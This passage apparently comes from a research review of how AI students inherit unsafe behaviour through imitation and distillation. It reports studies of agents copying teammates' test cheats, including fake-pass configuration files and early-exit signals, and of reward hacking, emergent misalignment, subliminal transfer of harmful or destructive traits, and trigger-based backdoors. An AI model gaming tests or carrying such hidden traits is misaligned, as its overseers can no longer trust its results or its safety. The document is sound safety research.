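SafeMIL was by far the safest on the three speed-limit tasks and lost little or no reward. On the circle task, its cost was eight times that of T-REX, and on the button task it did no better than plain cloning. The averages also don't show that in the worst fifth of its runs on the button task, its cost was 97 above the reference.

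The data made the problem easier than usual. The researchers built the unmarked set from recordings in the safest and least safe quarters of a larger collection, so it contained few borderline cases.

### Looking further ahead

*OSIL* (Burnwal, Bhatt and Ravindran, 2026) removes that restriction by including high-reward recordings with any level of cost. It learns a cost function from the same kind of comparison, and adds a second training objective that gives nearby steps in a recording similar internal representations. It then estimates Q(s, a), the total cost expected after taking action a in situation s, so it can penalise an action that is harmless in itself but leads to harm later.

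The policy minimises

−E[log π(a|s)] + αE[Q(s, π(s))].

The first part is behaviour cloning, and the second penalises expected cost, with a weight α that rises when the policy chooses costlier actions than the recordings do. Cloning serves as a substitute for the missing reward. If J is a policy's total reward, Burnwal and colleagues proved that

J(π) ≥ J(π_U) − [2ε/(1 − γ)]√D,

where π_U is the policy behind the unmarked recordings, ε is the most that one action can change the expected reward, and D is the largest KL divergence between the two policies in any situation. A learner that stays close to high-reward teachers therefore keeps most of their reward.

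However, the cloning loss still includes the teacher's bad acts. Suppose the teacher archives 80 percent of old logs and deletes the rest, and the weighted penalty is 0 for archiving and A for deleting. The policy with the lowest total loss deletes 7 percent of the time when A = 2, 1.8 percent when A = 10 and 0.2 percent when A = 100. The rate never reaches zero, because giving a recorded action zero probability would make the cloning loss infinite.

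Across the six tasks, OSIL was nearly 2.8 times as safe as the best earlier method. On the circle task, it became gradually less safe as the researchers cut the number of marked recordings from 50 to 5, but it remained safer than the other methods. It also remained safer when a fifth of the marks were wrong. But when the researchers marked low-reward recordings as bad along with high-cost ones, no method learned a safe policy on either of the two tasks tested. A robot can earn a low reward by standing still, circling or heading the wrong way, and a few dozen examples do not cover so many kinds of failure.

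The same limit applies to dangers. If all 50 of the file agent's marked sessions involve deleted folders, those sessions give the agent little reason to avoid overwriting a backup.

### Asking for the bad behaviour

To use inoculation prompting, developers only have to describe the bad behaviour, not mark each recording. They add an instruction asking for that behaviour to the training prompts, train the model on the unchanged demonstrations, and remove the instruction before using the model. For example, if a file agent learns from a teacher that deletes too much, developers might add "delete files freely to save space" to all its training prompts.

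Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, suggest that this works because the instruction makes the behaviour less surprising, so training puts less pressure on the model to change in general. In behaviour cloning, the push towards a recorded action is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model already gives that action. If the file agent deletes 5 percent of the time by default and 90 percent when told to delete freely, the push is proportional to 0.95 without the instruction and 0.10 with it.

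Tan and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 to answer mathematics problems in Spanish and in capital letters. When the training prompts included "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answered in English, often in capitals. With an instruction about capitals instead, it later answered in Spanish without capitals.

They also tested emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow fault, such as writing insecure code, makes a model harmful in unrelated conversations. Telling the model during training that it was a malicious assistant greatly reduced this wider harm for three datasets. The models still wrote insecure code, perhaps because the instruction described general malice and not the specific fault. For insecure code, telling the model that its programs often contained subtle errors also reduced the wider harm, but a similarly worded instruction that didn't mention errors did not.

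In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) independently tested the method on reward hacking, or scoring well by exploiting a flaw in the grading. They trained a small model only on programs that passed the visible test because the expected answer was written into them. With two of the four instructions they tried, the model later solved more problems correctly than it had before training. It had apparently learned from the cheating examples to follow instructions and write valid code, without learning to cheat. The method also reduced flattery, toxicity and reliance on a misleading clue in restaurant reviews.

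Instructions that drew out more of the bad behaviour before training usually protected better against it, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.90 in four of five tests. But small changes in wording could matter. "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked much better at stopping a model from agreeing with users' wrong answers than the same sentence beginning with "Respond".

### Behaviour that returns with the prompt

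Inoculation can leave the bad behaviour in the model, where a similar prompt can trigger it. In *Conditional misalignment* (2026), GPT-4.1 trained on another model's outputs gave misaligned answers about 21.8 percent of the time when researchers used the exact inoculation prompt. Training GPT-4.1 on its own outputs instead reduced this to about 11.7 percent and removed the effect of prompts that were only similar. The same change helped with DeepSeek-V3.1 but not with Qwen3-32B.

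Even a prompt that forbids the behaviour can bring it back. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) reports that negated versions of an inoculation prompt often still produced misaligned answers. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) found that a prompt restored more of the behaviour when it put the model in an internal state closer to the one the inoculation prompt produced, and that similarity of wording was a weaker predictor.

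A file agent with this problem might behave well until it read a folder's instructions about deleting files. If one folder in 50 contained such instructions, and the agent wrongly deleted files in a fifth of those folders, its overall q would be 0.004, about the limit for a loss of 100. Tests without such instructions would show no deletions.

*Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) tested stratified inoculation, which mixes in clean examples, on prompts that did not ask for the bad behaviour. This method leaked less of the behaviour than ordinary inoculation in all 36 comparisons, and the difference was statistically clear in 33 of them.

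The method also depends on the model following the instruction. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) reports that safety-trained models often refuse, and that asking them to play a villainous adviser drew out more of the behaviour. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026) notes that Anthropic used inoculation in training Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview, but that it only partially protects against reward hacking in reinforcement learning.

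### Safe teachers and unfamiliar tasks

Even if developers could mark and remove every bad demonstration, so that the teacher was entirely safe, the student might still fail to copy the teacher's safety on new tasks. *Why Does Agentic Safety Fail to Generalize Across Tasks?* (Slutzky, Slor and colleagues, 2026) compared students of safe teachers with students of teachers that did the same tasks while ignoring safety.

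In one experiment, a neural network learned to fly a simulated quadcopter to different targets. One safe teacher avoided forbidden regions, and another could cope with the worst pushes from an outside force of limited strength. In a second experiment, the small language model Llama-3.2-1B learned to manage customer records in a simulated browser by imitating GPT-5.2. The safe version of GPT-5.2 had to follow rules such as notifying users before saving personal information and warning them about invalid email addresses.

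The table shows imitation error, which measures how far the student's actions were from the teacher's. The two experiments use different scales.

| Student and teacher | Error on training tasks | Error on new tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Quadcopter, unsafe teacher | 0.33 | 24.8 |
| Quadcopter, teacher that avoids forbidden regions | 0.61 | 144.7 |
| Quadcopter, teacher that copes with pushes | 0.71 | 194.2 |
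| Language agent, unsafe teacher | 15.8 | 16.9 |
| Language agent, safe teacher | 16.5 | 25.9 |

Copying a safe teacher was almost as easy as copying an unsafe one on familiar tasks, but much harder on new ones. This is probably because a small change in the task can require a large change in how to do it safely. For example, if two targets lie close together behind a wall, a pilot that ignores the wall flies almost the same straight line to both, while a safe pilot may have to fly around opposite ends of the wall to reach them.

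Slutzky and colleagues made this precise for a simple control system, whose state x changes according to

x(next) = Ax + Bu + Dw,

where u is the agent's action and w is an outside disturbance. A, B and D are matrices of fixed numbers. The reward at each step is −xᵀQx − uᵀRu, so the matrix Q determines the task and R penalises strong actions. For each Q, the best action is a matrix K(Q) multiplied by the state. An unsafe teacher uses the K that is best on average under random disturbances, and a safe one uses the K that is best under the worst disturbance of a limited total size.

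The Lipschitz constant of K is the largest ratio between a change in K and the change in Q that caused it. A function with a high constant is generally harder to learn from examples. Under certain conditions, Slutzky and colleagues proved that

Lip(K_safe) ≥ α³ / [‖A‖(2 + 4‖B‖²‖R⁻¹‖)] × Lip(K_unsafe),

where ‖·‖ measures the size of a matrix and α, at most 1, measures how well the matrices line up. If α, ‖B‖ and ‖R⁻¹‖ are all 1, the factor is 1/(6‖A‖). At ‖A‖ = 0.05 the safe teacher's constant must be at least 3.3 times the unsafe one's. At ‖A‖ = 0.25 the factor is only 0.67, so the proof does not guarantee that safety is harder to learn. In simulations, however, the safe teacher's constant was consistently higher, even when the conditions of the proof did not hold.

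These results mean that recordings of only safe behavior are not enough. A file agent that has seen ordinary folders cleared safely may learn how to clear a new kind of folder but not which check that folder needs first. The results are still not a reason to choose an unsafe teacher, because imitation error does not measure harm, and a student that copies an unsafe teacher perfectly is as unsafe as the teacher.

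### Cheats that spread despite their labels

A learner can also read a label beside an example without any training. The AI agents that copied their teammates' cheating in Vaid's study read labels this way. The study consisted of 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents from six frontier models. Each problem included a faulty test that expected a wrong value, so every correct program failed it. Agents had instructions to stop and explain if they could not complete the task.

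Most of the experiments used the model gpt-5.6-luna. When it worked alone, it cheated 7 percent of the time. In teams, 33 percent of agents cheated in the first round, before they had seen anyone else's work. Vaid traced the higher rate to a sentence in the team instructions saying that the system accepted code that passed the visible tests. Of 68 single agents given that sentence, 30 cheated, compared with only 4 of 68 team agents who weren't given it, even though the team agents had the same kind of empty shared record.

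One accepted cheat in the record raised the rate from 44 to 96 percent for gpt-5.6-luna, from 9 to 86 percent for gpt-4.1 and from 17 to 58 percent for gpt-5.6-terra. Three accepted cheats raised it to 100, 94 and 68 percent, respectively. The 94 percent given earlier is the rate for gpt-5.6-luna agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat in the shared record.

Vaid then kept the cheat the same and changed what accompanied it. These results are all for gpt-5.6-luna:

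| Change | Cheated before the change | Cheated after the change |
|---|---|---|
| Add a line saying that an audit reversed the acceptance and penalised the cheater | 96% | 68% |
| Remove the sentence about how the system accepts code | 96% | 81% |
| Remove the "accepted" and "rejected" labels | 96% | 88% |
| Admit that the visible test is faulty | 95% | 81% |
| Add an honest agent's note to the record, giving up on the task | 96% | 93% |

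Telling agents that a cheat was unacceptable therefore reduced copying but did not stop it. Rejections from the AI reviewer mentioned earlier had the same effect, with 34 percent of agents still cheating.

Cheating could also carry over to a new problem with an empty record. In the same conversation, 70 percent of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on the next problem, compared with 32 percent of those that had started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39 and 32 percent. Clearing the context therefore removed most of the effect, which came from the conversation itself.

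### Networks and warnings

To test how far cheating would spread from one agent, Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent could see six neighbours' unlabelled code from the previous round. One planted agent cheated every round, and 64 planted agents always submitted honest work. On the first problem, the share of cheaters rose from 11 percent in the round after the first cheat to 30 percent three rounds later. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44 percent of the time, compared with 2 percent for the others. When the agents moved to a second problem, all 3,055 followed the rule.

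Some of the cheating may have come from seeing honest work fail. In a separate experiment, 14 percent of agents cheated after seeing six honest teammates fail the faulty test, although they had seen no cheat to copy.

Warnings reduced cheating if they came before the system accepted the cheat. When the cheat had no label, a message in the team chat that named the faulty test and the rule cut the number of cheaters from 54 of 84 agents to 18. When one of six teammates had cheated, one warning cut the number from 61 of 80 to 12, and a second cut it to 2. In the networks, cheating after three rounds was 12 percent with warnings and 30 percent without them. But after the system had accepted the cheat, 82 percent of agents cheated despite a warning.

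The exception was Claude Opus 5.5, which always reported the faulty test instead of copying an accepted cheat. Its reports show that it understood the problem, so lack of ability is unlikely to explain why it did not cheat. Vaid tested only one Anthropic model, so the result does not show which part of the model's training made the difference.

### Permission or method

Vaid offers two explanations for the copying. The label may act as permission, since it shows what the system tolerates. Or the example may supply a method, since the agent has failed to pass the test honestly and now sees code that works.

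When agents saw only the acceptance sentence, with no example to copy, 44 percent cheated. This is the best evidence that agents cheat because they think it is permitted. Agents also cited acceptance in their written reasoning, although such reasoning can leave out the real cause. But permission cannot explain why 68 percent copied a cheat that an audit had penalised. The higher rate suggests that the example itself encouraged cheating despite the penalty, though the comparison is rough because the figures come from different experiments.

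Seeing a violation may influence people even when it neither gives them permission nor shows them how to commit one. In a 2008 study, Kees Keizer and colleagues attached flyers to bicycles in an alley with a sign forbidding graffiti. When the walls were clean, 33 percent of cyclists dropped the flyer on the ground, but 69 percent did when there was graffiti. Nobody had approved the graffiti, and the cyclists already knew how to litter. Seeing that one rule had been broken apparently made another seem less binding. Seeing rejected cheats could have had the same effect on Vaid's agents.

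Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) found a different ranking of models in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*. They used reinforcement learning to produce small models that cheated on programming tests, then gave those models' passing code to other models as reference material. One source model mostly cheated by adding a configuration file that made failed tests appear to pass, while another mostly ended the test program early with a signal that meant success. The table shows how often models cheated after seeing ten examples. The last column covers only tasks where the first attempt had failed and the model could revise its code.

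| Model | Configuration file, first attempt | Early exit, first attempt | Configuration file, after failing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 85% | 19% | 18% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 17% | 12% | 44% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 77% | 15% | 81% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.4% | 0% | 25% |

In this study, an Anthropic model copied the most and an OpenAI model hardly copied at all on its first attempt, whereas every OpenAI model Vaid tested copied readily. The results do not directly contradict each other, because the studies tested different model versions and tricks. Claude Opus 5 copied much less than Opus 4.7 on its first attempt, so Opus 5.5 may continue that improvement. GPT-5.5 looked safe until its own code failed, and honest code always fails in Vaid's problems. A model's tendency to copy is therefore not fixed, and one test cannot measure it.

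Hu and colleagues also provide evidence that the method of cheating affects how often models copy it. Both tricks achieved a pass, but models copied the one using a configuration file more often, perhaps because the file looked like a normal part of a test setup. In one chain of agents working on hard tasks, the agents added increasingly persuasive justifications to the cheat as they passed it on, and cheating became more common.

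Their mathematical model explains why hard tasks make this worse. Suppose each agent sees k passing programs. Let θ be its chance of cheating if exactly one of them is a cheat, and u its chance of passing honestly if none are. When cheats are rare, their share of all passing programs is multiplied at each step by

R = kθ/u.

With k = 5 and θ = 0.1, R is 0.63 if agents pass honestly 80 percent of the time, so cheating dies out. If they pass honestly only 30 percent of the time, R is 1.67 and cheating spreads. The difference arises because cheats make up a smaller share of successes when agents pass honestly more often. In Vaid's problems, no honest program could pass the visible tests, so every success was a cheat.

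### Labels in training and labels in context

SafeMIL and Vaid's agents both had examples marked as bad, but the marks affected them differently. SafeMIL uses the marks to calculate a cost function, which determines how much each recording counts in training. The policy never reads the marks, so it cannot ignore them. An agent that reads a shared record sees "rejected" only as text in its context, next to working code that shows how to pass. It may avoid the code because of that word or copy it anyway.

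Inoculation prompting falls between these. Developers use the description in training, but the model also reads it and learns to associate the behaviour with those words. As a result, the model doesn't show the behaviour in ordinary conversations, but shows it again when similar words appear.

A bad example in context can therefore do more harm than no example, even when it is correctly labeled. Suppose the file agent copied rejected deletions as often as Vaid's agents cheated after seeing the reviewer's rejections, so that its q was 0.34. With b = 1 and L = 10, its average result would be −2.74. If it had seen only honest work and acted unsafely 4 percent of the time, as Vaid's agents did, the average would be 0.56. The safer choice is to keep the marked sessions for training a cost function and leave the harmful commands out of the records that working agents read. Vaid did not test whether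 removing a rejected cheat stops it from spreading, but suggests this as the next experiment.

Having another agent review the work also helps, as long as a misleading label does not influence the reviewer. In tests by Hu and colleagues, separate reviewers blocked most cheats, but most reviewers let more through when they could see that the code had passed the faulty tests. Reviewers that caught nearly every cheat also rejected some genuine solutions. Asking the programming agent to check its own work reduced cheating in every model, but most models still produced some cheats.

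Developers can apply these remedies only to behaviour that a person or system has recognised as bad, so the remedies don't cover harmful traits that a student can pick up from harmless-looking data.

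## Harmful traits that travel with useful skills

A developer who distils a partly unsafe teacher can throw out every recording of the teacher doing something harmful and train the student on the rest. This works only if the harm is confined to the discarded recordings. A model's harmless outputs can carry traces of its other traits, and a student may pick up those traits along with the skill.

### Preferences hidden in numbers

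Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues described this effect in 2025 and named it subliminal learning. Their work was published in Nature in 2026. They told a language model that it loved owls and had it continue lists of random numbers. They discarded any output that contained more than correctly formatted numbers, then trained another copy of the original model on the rest. This student named owls as its favourite animal much more often than a control student trained on an ordinary model's numbers. Code and written reasoning could also carry traits, and the traits could include misalignment.

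The number lists look ordinary. In *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, Van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026) repeated the experiment with 10,000 filtered lists per student. They trained a simple classifier to tell a panda-loving teacher's lists from an ordinary model's, and it scored 0.53, where guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

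### Why the base model matters

The effect is strongest when teacher and student start as the same model, and Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem that helps explain why. Suppose both start with the same weights, and training changes the teacher's weights by a small amount Δ. Let J be the matrix that gives the effect of each weight on each output. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about JΔ. One small training step that reduces the squared difference changes the student's weights by ηJᵀJΔ, where η is the step size. The overlap between this change and the teacher's is

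Δ · ηJᵀJΔ = η‖JΔ‖²,

which is never negative. Imitating the teacher on any subject therefore moves the student in the teacher's direction, or at least not away from it.

A student can pick up a harmful trait by imitating a teacher on a harmless task. Suppose both start as copies of a model with two weights, where w₁ + w₂ is the output on number tasks and w₂ is the tendency to delete files. Further training raises the teacher's w₂ by 0.1, which also raises its number output by 0.1. When the student is trained to match that output, gradient descent raises each of its weights by 0.05. The student gains half of the teacher's extra tendency to delete files, although it trained only on numbers. In a student with a different base model, the weights that produce numbers might not affect deletion.

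The theorem covers one small step, while real training takes many. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift*, studied how the effect builds up. For each output r, they calculated a preference gap,

G(r) = log P(r | biased prompt) − average of log P(r | neutral prompt),

where the average covers several neutral prompts. Over a biased teacher's own outputs, the expected gap is an average of KL divergences, so it is positive whenever the biased prompt changes the outputs at all. An example's gap was a poor guide to the effect of training on that example once, with correlations between 0.05 and 0.27. When the researchers sorted examples into groups by gap and trained a student on each group for 200 steps, the correlation between a group's gap and its student's drift towards the trait was between 0.77 and 0.85.

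A filter that checks examples one at a time can easily miss such a weak signal. If a biased teacher writes a certain digit 11 percent of the time instead of 10 percent, no single digit is suspicious. But 10,000 digits would contain about 100 extra copies of it, more than three times the usual chance variation. Demonstrations of subliminal learning usually rely on tens of thousands of examples, according to *Why Subliminal Learning Needs So Much Data* (2026).

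Liu and colleagues also tested the role of the base model by training students on number lists from teachers given a malicious prompt. A Qwen student of a Qwen teacher gave misaligned answers 45 percent of the time, and a Gemma student of a Gemma teacher did so 8 percent of the time. The rate was below 1 percent in all six pairings of different models. It was also below 1 percent when a Llama model taught another copy of itself, so a shared base model is not always enough to pass on misalignment.

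In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) traced most of the effect to a steering vector, a single direction in a model's internal activations. A prompt about loving cats shifts the teacher's activations in this direction, and training on the teacher's numbers shifts the student's activations similarly. When the researchers removed the vector from the teacher while it wrote the numbers, the preference barely transferred. They argue that a steering vector affects both meaningful content, such as mentions of cats, and quirks peculiar to one model, such as its choice of numbers. Filtering removes the mentions of cats but leaves the quirks, and training a different model on those quirks doesn't have the same effect.

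### When the effect disappears

Reproductions on open models found that the effect is real but varies by model and preference. In one experiment by van der Weijden and colleagues, a Qwen student trained on numbers from a teacher that favored Donald Trump mentioned him in 78 percent of its answers, compared with 0.06 percent for the control. Gemma showed a weaker effect and Ministral almost none. Qwen students of teachers that favored elephants, dogs or tigers named those animals less often than the control did.

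The training method matters too. Most of these experiments used LoRA, which leaves a model's original weights fixed and learns a small correction to them. For a matrix W₀, the corrected version is

W = W₀ + (α/r)BA,

where α sets the size of the correction and the rank r limits its complexity. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, a rank of 8 means training about 66,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found that transfer was strongest at middling ranks and disappeared when they trained all the weights. Blank and colleagues also found no transfer of animal preferences with full training.

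How often a student shows the trait can also depend on the prompt. One student trained by Nief and colleagues named wolves in 50 percent of answers under the system prompt used in training, but in only 13 percent with no system prompt. Another did so in 98 percent of answers under its training prompt and 0.9 percent under a different one. A developer who tests a student only under a prompt not used in training could therefore miss the trait.

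### A student of a deletion-prone teacher

Dang and colleagues found that a preference for deletion can spread, just as a harmless preference for wolves can. They trained a Llama model with 8 billion parameters on 150 tasks where deletion was the right response, until it chose deletion on at least 80 percent of similar tasks. This teacher then wrote 400 plans for harmless jobs, such as recording the results of a load test. The researchers discarded every plan that named a destructive tool or contained a word such as "remove", "clean" or "discard", and trained a copy of the original Llama on the rest. A developer might filter the file agent's training data in the same way, keeping the teacher's backups and reports and discarding its deletions.

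The student then faced 100 ambiguous tasks, such as dealing with a suspicious file. Across 1,500 trials, its first action was destructive 35.5 percent of the time, compared with 1.2 percent for the original model. In a second test, the agents could look things up before acting, and their actions took effect in a simulated system. The student irreversibly destroyed something in 33.9 percent of these episodes, compared with 6.4 percent for the original.

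Distillation itself might have caused some of this, so the researchers also trained students of two control teachers. One had learned random harmless tasks. The other, the format-matched control, had learned the same 150 tasks with a reversible tool in place of each destructive one.

| Model | Destructive first, acting at once | Destructive first, able to investigate | Episodes ending in destruction |
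|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 1.2% | 3.2% | 6.4% |
| Student of random-task teacher | 16.4% | 5.1% | 5.4% |
| Student of format-matched teacher | 6.9% | 4.9% | 11.2% |
| Student of deletion-prone teacher | 35.5% | 24.9% | 33.9% |

All three teachers wrote short plans that went straight to an action, and their students learned to do the same. This made even the control students more destructive when they had to act immediately. When the control students could investigate, their first choices were nearly as safe as the original model's, but the deletion-prone teacher's student was still 20 percentage points more destructive than the format-matched control.

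For the file agent, this difference could decide whether copying is worthwhile. If each destructive episode counts as a bad deletion with L = 10 and every other episode is worth 1, the original model averages 0.30 per task and the student averages −2.73. The student would be worse than the model it started from, even though it was shown no deletions.

### Why the filter missed it

The plans that passed the filter used less consequential tools than the format-matched teacher's plans, so a student that copied only the visible choices should have become more cautious. Dang and colleagues also had another language model look for any hint of disposal in the filtered plans. It removed one of the 1,200 plans, and the students' average rate of destructive first choices afterwards was 41.8 percent, no lower than before.

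The filter itself may have passed on information. Across three training runs with different random seeds, it kept 64, 245 and 127 of the 400 plans, and the students made destructive first choices 59.8, 8.8 and 37.8 percent of the time. The student trained on the fewest plans was the most destructive. If a filter removes most plans for some kinds of task, it changes which tasks the student sees, and no check of individual plans can detect that. But the filter also removed more plans from the more biased teachers, which could explain the pattern, and larger models passed on the bias even when the filter kept most of their data. Dang and colleagues could not determine what carried the bias.

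Results varied widely between seeds, so a good result for one student is weak evidence about the next. Removing the one plan that the language model flagged raised the safest student's rate from 8.8 to 27.8 percent. When a Llama teacher trained Qwen students, two made destructive first choices more than 35 percent of the time and the third only 3.6 percent, compared with 16.2 percent for the original Qwen model.

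### Correct answers from a harm-accepting teacher

Critical filters, which keep only outputs that pass a test against the world, can also let a harmful trait through. In *Imprinting*, Tang and Yen (2026) trained two versions of Qwen3-32B on the same 22 scenarios, one to accept harm to people in pursuit of a goal and the other to avoid it. They then tested both on ManagerBench, in which an agent must choose between its goal and avoiding a stated risk to people. The harm-accepting version avoided harm in 25 percent of scenarios and the harm-avoiding version in 56 percent, but the two scored almost the same on knowledge tests.

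Both versions then answered the same science and reasoning questions, and Tang and Yen kept only the correct answers. They trained students with other base models (Qwen2.5-7B, Ministral-8B and Granite-4.1-8B) on these answers. The students generally got better at the questions but also shifted towards their teacher's attitude to harm. Qwen2.5-7B avoided harm in 58.7 percent of scenarios after learning from the harm-avoiding teacher and in 31.0 percent after learning from the harm-accepting one, a gap of 27.7 points. For Granite, the gap was 23.5 points.

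Two Mistral teachers produced weaker and less consistent effects, with little difference between the Granite students. On two benchmarks that measure how often a model complies with harmful requests, the students showed no consistent pattern by teacher, so a developer who tested only refusals could miss a large difference in how the students weigh harm against their goals.

These results seem to conflict with the finding that lists of numbers did not carry malicious behaviour between models. The difference may be that a written answer contains choices of phrasing and emphasis that mean much the same to any language model, while a list of numbers contains mainly one model's quirks. If so, starting from a different base model would protect a student from some hidden signals but not from those in ordinary prose.

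### The two percent of tokens where teachers differ

Simon Schrodi and colleagues had traced subliminal learning in number lists to divergence tokens, the few tokens (pieces of text) where teachers with different traits would write different things. To find these in their teachers' answers, Tang and Yen gave both teachers the text up to each point and recorded which token each would write next. They counted a position as divergent if the teacher that wrote the answer predicted the actual token and the other teacher predicted a different one.

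About 2 percent of positions were divergence tokens, and many were ordinary words. In the harm-accepting teacher's answers, 35 percent of occurrences of "how" were divergence tokens, so banning particular words would not isolate the signal. Instead, the researchers left the divergent positions out of the training loss. For comparison, they trained other students in which they left out the same number of randomly chosen positions.

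| Positions left out | Gap for Qwen2.5-7B | Gap for Granite-4.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.7 points | 23.5 points |
| Random positions | 27.1 points | 26.1 points |
| Divergence tokens | 19.6 points | 9.5 points |

Leaving out the divergence tokens did not significantly reduce accuracy, but a gap remained in both models. The gap also remained when each of the three student models paraphrased the teachers' answers. In every combination, the harm-avoiding teacher's student still avoided more harm.

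The trait could also pass to students that never saw the teacher's writing. In on-policy distillation, the student writes its own answers and the teacher only scores the tokens, so there is no teacher text to filter. For Qwen2.5-7B, students trained on the harm-avoiding teacher's scores avoided harm 7.4 points more often than those trained on the harm-accepting teacher's scores. For Granite, the difference was 9.1 points.

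Finding divergence tokens also requires a second teacher with a different trait, which a developer may not have. *Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?* (Weckbecker, Jena and colleagues, 2026) tested methods that instead use gradients to estimate how much each piece of training data contributed to a behaviour. The best method worked well at identifying the data behind a Qwen student's preference for dogs, but less well for elephants. Removing tokens was more effective than removing whole examples. These methods also need examples of the behaviour to start from, so they can't search for a trait that nobody has thought of.

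### Safety training after distillation

Developers often give a model safety training after distillation. Tang and Yen tested three kinds on students of the harm-accepting teacher and students of the ordinary Qwen3-32B. In supervised fine-tuning, the students imitated answers from a safety dataset. In two versions of direct preference optimization, they learned to favour the better of two answers, with general safety pairs in one version and pairs resembling ManagerBench in the other. The table shows how often each student avoided harm.

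| Later training | Qwen2.5-7B, ordinary teacher | Qwen2.5-7B, harm-accepting teacher | Granite, ordinary teacher | Granite, harm-accepting teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46% | 31% | 45% | 28% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 3% | 3% | 8% | 4% |
| General preference pairs | 52% | 39% | 73% | 66% |
| Targeted preference pairs | 54% | 39% | 63% | 55% |

Preference training helped every student but did not remove the teacher's influence. For Qwen2.5-7B, the student of the harm-accepting teacher still avoided less harm after preference training than the ordinary teacher's student had before it. For Granite, preference training more than offset the bad teacher's influence, but it also made the students more reluctant to act when only property was at risk. Supervised fine-tuning made every student worse at avoiding harm and much more willing to comply with harmful requests.

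ManagerBench treats damage to property alone as acceptable, so a good score there would not show that an agent is careful with files. Tang and Yen did find some effect on tool use in another test, where agents whose safe tool kept failing could switch to a harmful one. When the harmful tool's name made the harm obvious, students of the harm-accepting teacher chose it more often than students of the harm-avoiding teacher did. The results were less consistent when the same tool had an innocent name.

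### Triggers that sampled text leaves behind

Some harmful traits transfer less easily through text. Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation*, trained teachers to refuse requests that contained a trigger, such as the word "BadMagic" or the number 86465, and to respond normally otherwise. The teachers refused at least 98.5 percent of requests with a trigger. The researchers then trained students on number lists or answers to general questions that included no triggered refusals.

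Students that learned from the teachers' text refused 1.7 percent of triggered requests on average, slightly less than the 2.2 percent for the original models. Students that learned from the teachers' token probabilities inherited much more of the tendency to refuse. When the trigger was made of the common words "name", "difference" and "many" and the training data was general questions, a Qwen student refused 69 percent of triggered requests and a Gemma student refused 85.5 percent.

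The difference between hard and soft labels can explain this. Suppose one of the trigger words alone raises the teacher's chance of refusing to 1 in 10,000. Even if that word appeared in all 3,000 training questions, the sampled answers used as hard labels would have only a 26 percent chance of including any refusals. Soft labels give the teacher's full probabilities, so they would include the small increase for every question.

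A trait that affects many outputs leaves more evidence in the text. Mansurov and colleagues also trained teachers on science benchmarks and found that their students' scores improved, even when the students trained only on number lists. The evidence from one benchmark is weak because a small Qwen student answered seven more of the 198 questions correctly, but it also gained four when its teacher had no benchmark training. The difference is more convincing on the other benchmark, where the benchmark-trained teacher's student scored 56 percent and the ordinary teacher's student scored 47 percent.

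The finding about triggers is also tentative, because most of the results come from a single training run. Mansurov and colleagues also updated all the weights of their backdoor students, and animal preferences did not transfer under full training either, so the training method may explain the result. But Dang and colleagues used LoRA and got a similar result, which supports the finding. They trained a teacher to act destructively only after a trigger phrase, and its students' rates of destructive choices changed by no more than one percentage point. That teacher had learned its trigger imperfectly, so a teacher that had learned it better might still have passed it on.

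If the file agent's teacher deletes carelessly only in folders with a certain name, a student trained on text about other folders may not pick up the habit. But it will not have learned to handle folders with that name safely, and will need to learn that from another source.

### Limiting what the student learns

A developer who knows which trait to avoid can monitor it during training. Liu and colleagues measured a student's drift towards a trait by how its probabilities for a fixed set of test answers changed. If δ is this drift, training minimises

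L + λ[max(0, δ − τ_high)² + max(0, τ_low − δ)²],

where L is the ordinary imitation loss and λ sets the strength of the penalty. There is no penalty while δ stays between the limits τ_low and τ_high. For a Qwen student of a malicious teacher, this cut misaligned answers from 29.5 to 6.4 percent with no measurable loss of accuracy on the number task. Achieving the same reduction with a KL penalty lowered accuracy by about 12 points. But the method limits only the traits it measures, just as inoculation prompting needs a description of the behaviour to suppress.

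Selective distillation takes less from the teacher in the first place. Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Disagreement Is Learnable*, developed a way to choose which tokens a student should learn from in on-policy distillation. Each token gets the score

D × C.

D measures how much the teacher's and student's predictions for a token differ, and C is the probability that the teacher gives to the student's 16 most likely choices. Both are rescaled to run from 0 to 1. A token scores high when the teacher's prediction differs substantially from the student's but still favours choices that the student already rates as plausible. A small Qwen student trained on only the top-scoring 10 percent of tokens averaged 44.9 on six benchmarks, compared with 42.4 when trained on all tokens. In other teacher-student pairings, training on 5 or 10 percent of tokens usually worked about as well as training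 on the full set, or better.

If so few tokens can teach the skill, a developer can leave out any that look suspicious, including divergence tokens, and still teach it. But choosing tokens by score alone does not make a student safer. Suppose the file agent's student would archive an old log 95 percent of the time and delete it 5 percent, while its teacher would delete it 80 percent of the time. The two disagree strongly, and both options are among the student's most likely choices, so the method would give this token a high score and select it, even though the developer wants to leave it out. Wang and colleagues' six benchmarks measure mathematics, programming, factual knowledge and instruction following, but not harmful traits.

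### Filtering the data or replacing the teacher

Filtering is most likely to be enough when the student sees only sampled text and the harm depends on a rare trigger that the text doesn't contain. Using a different base model from the teacher's gives some further protection. If the student will learn from the teacher's probabilities, developers should assume that it could inherit triggered behaviour too.

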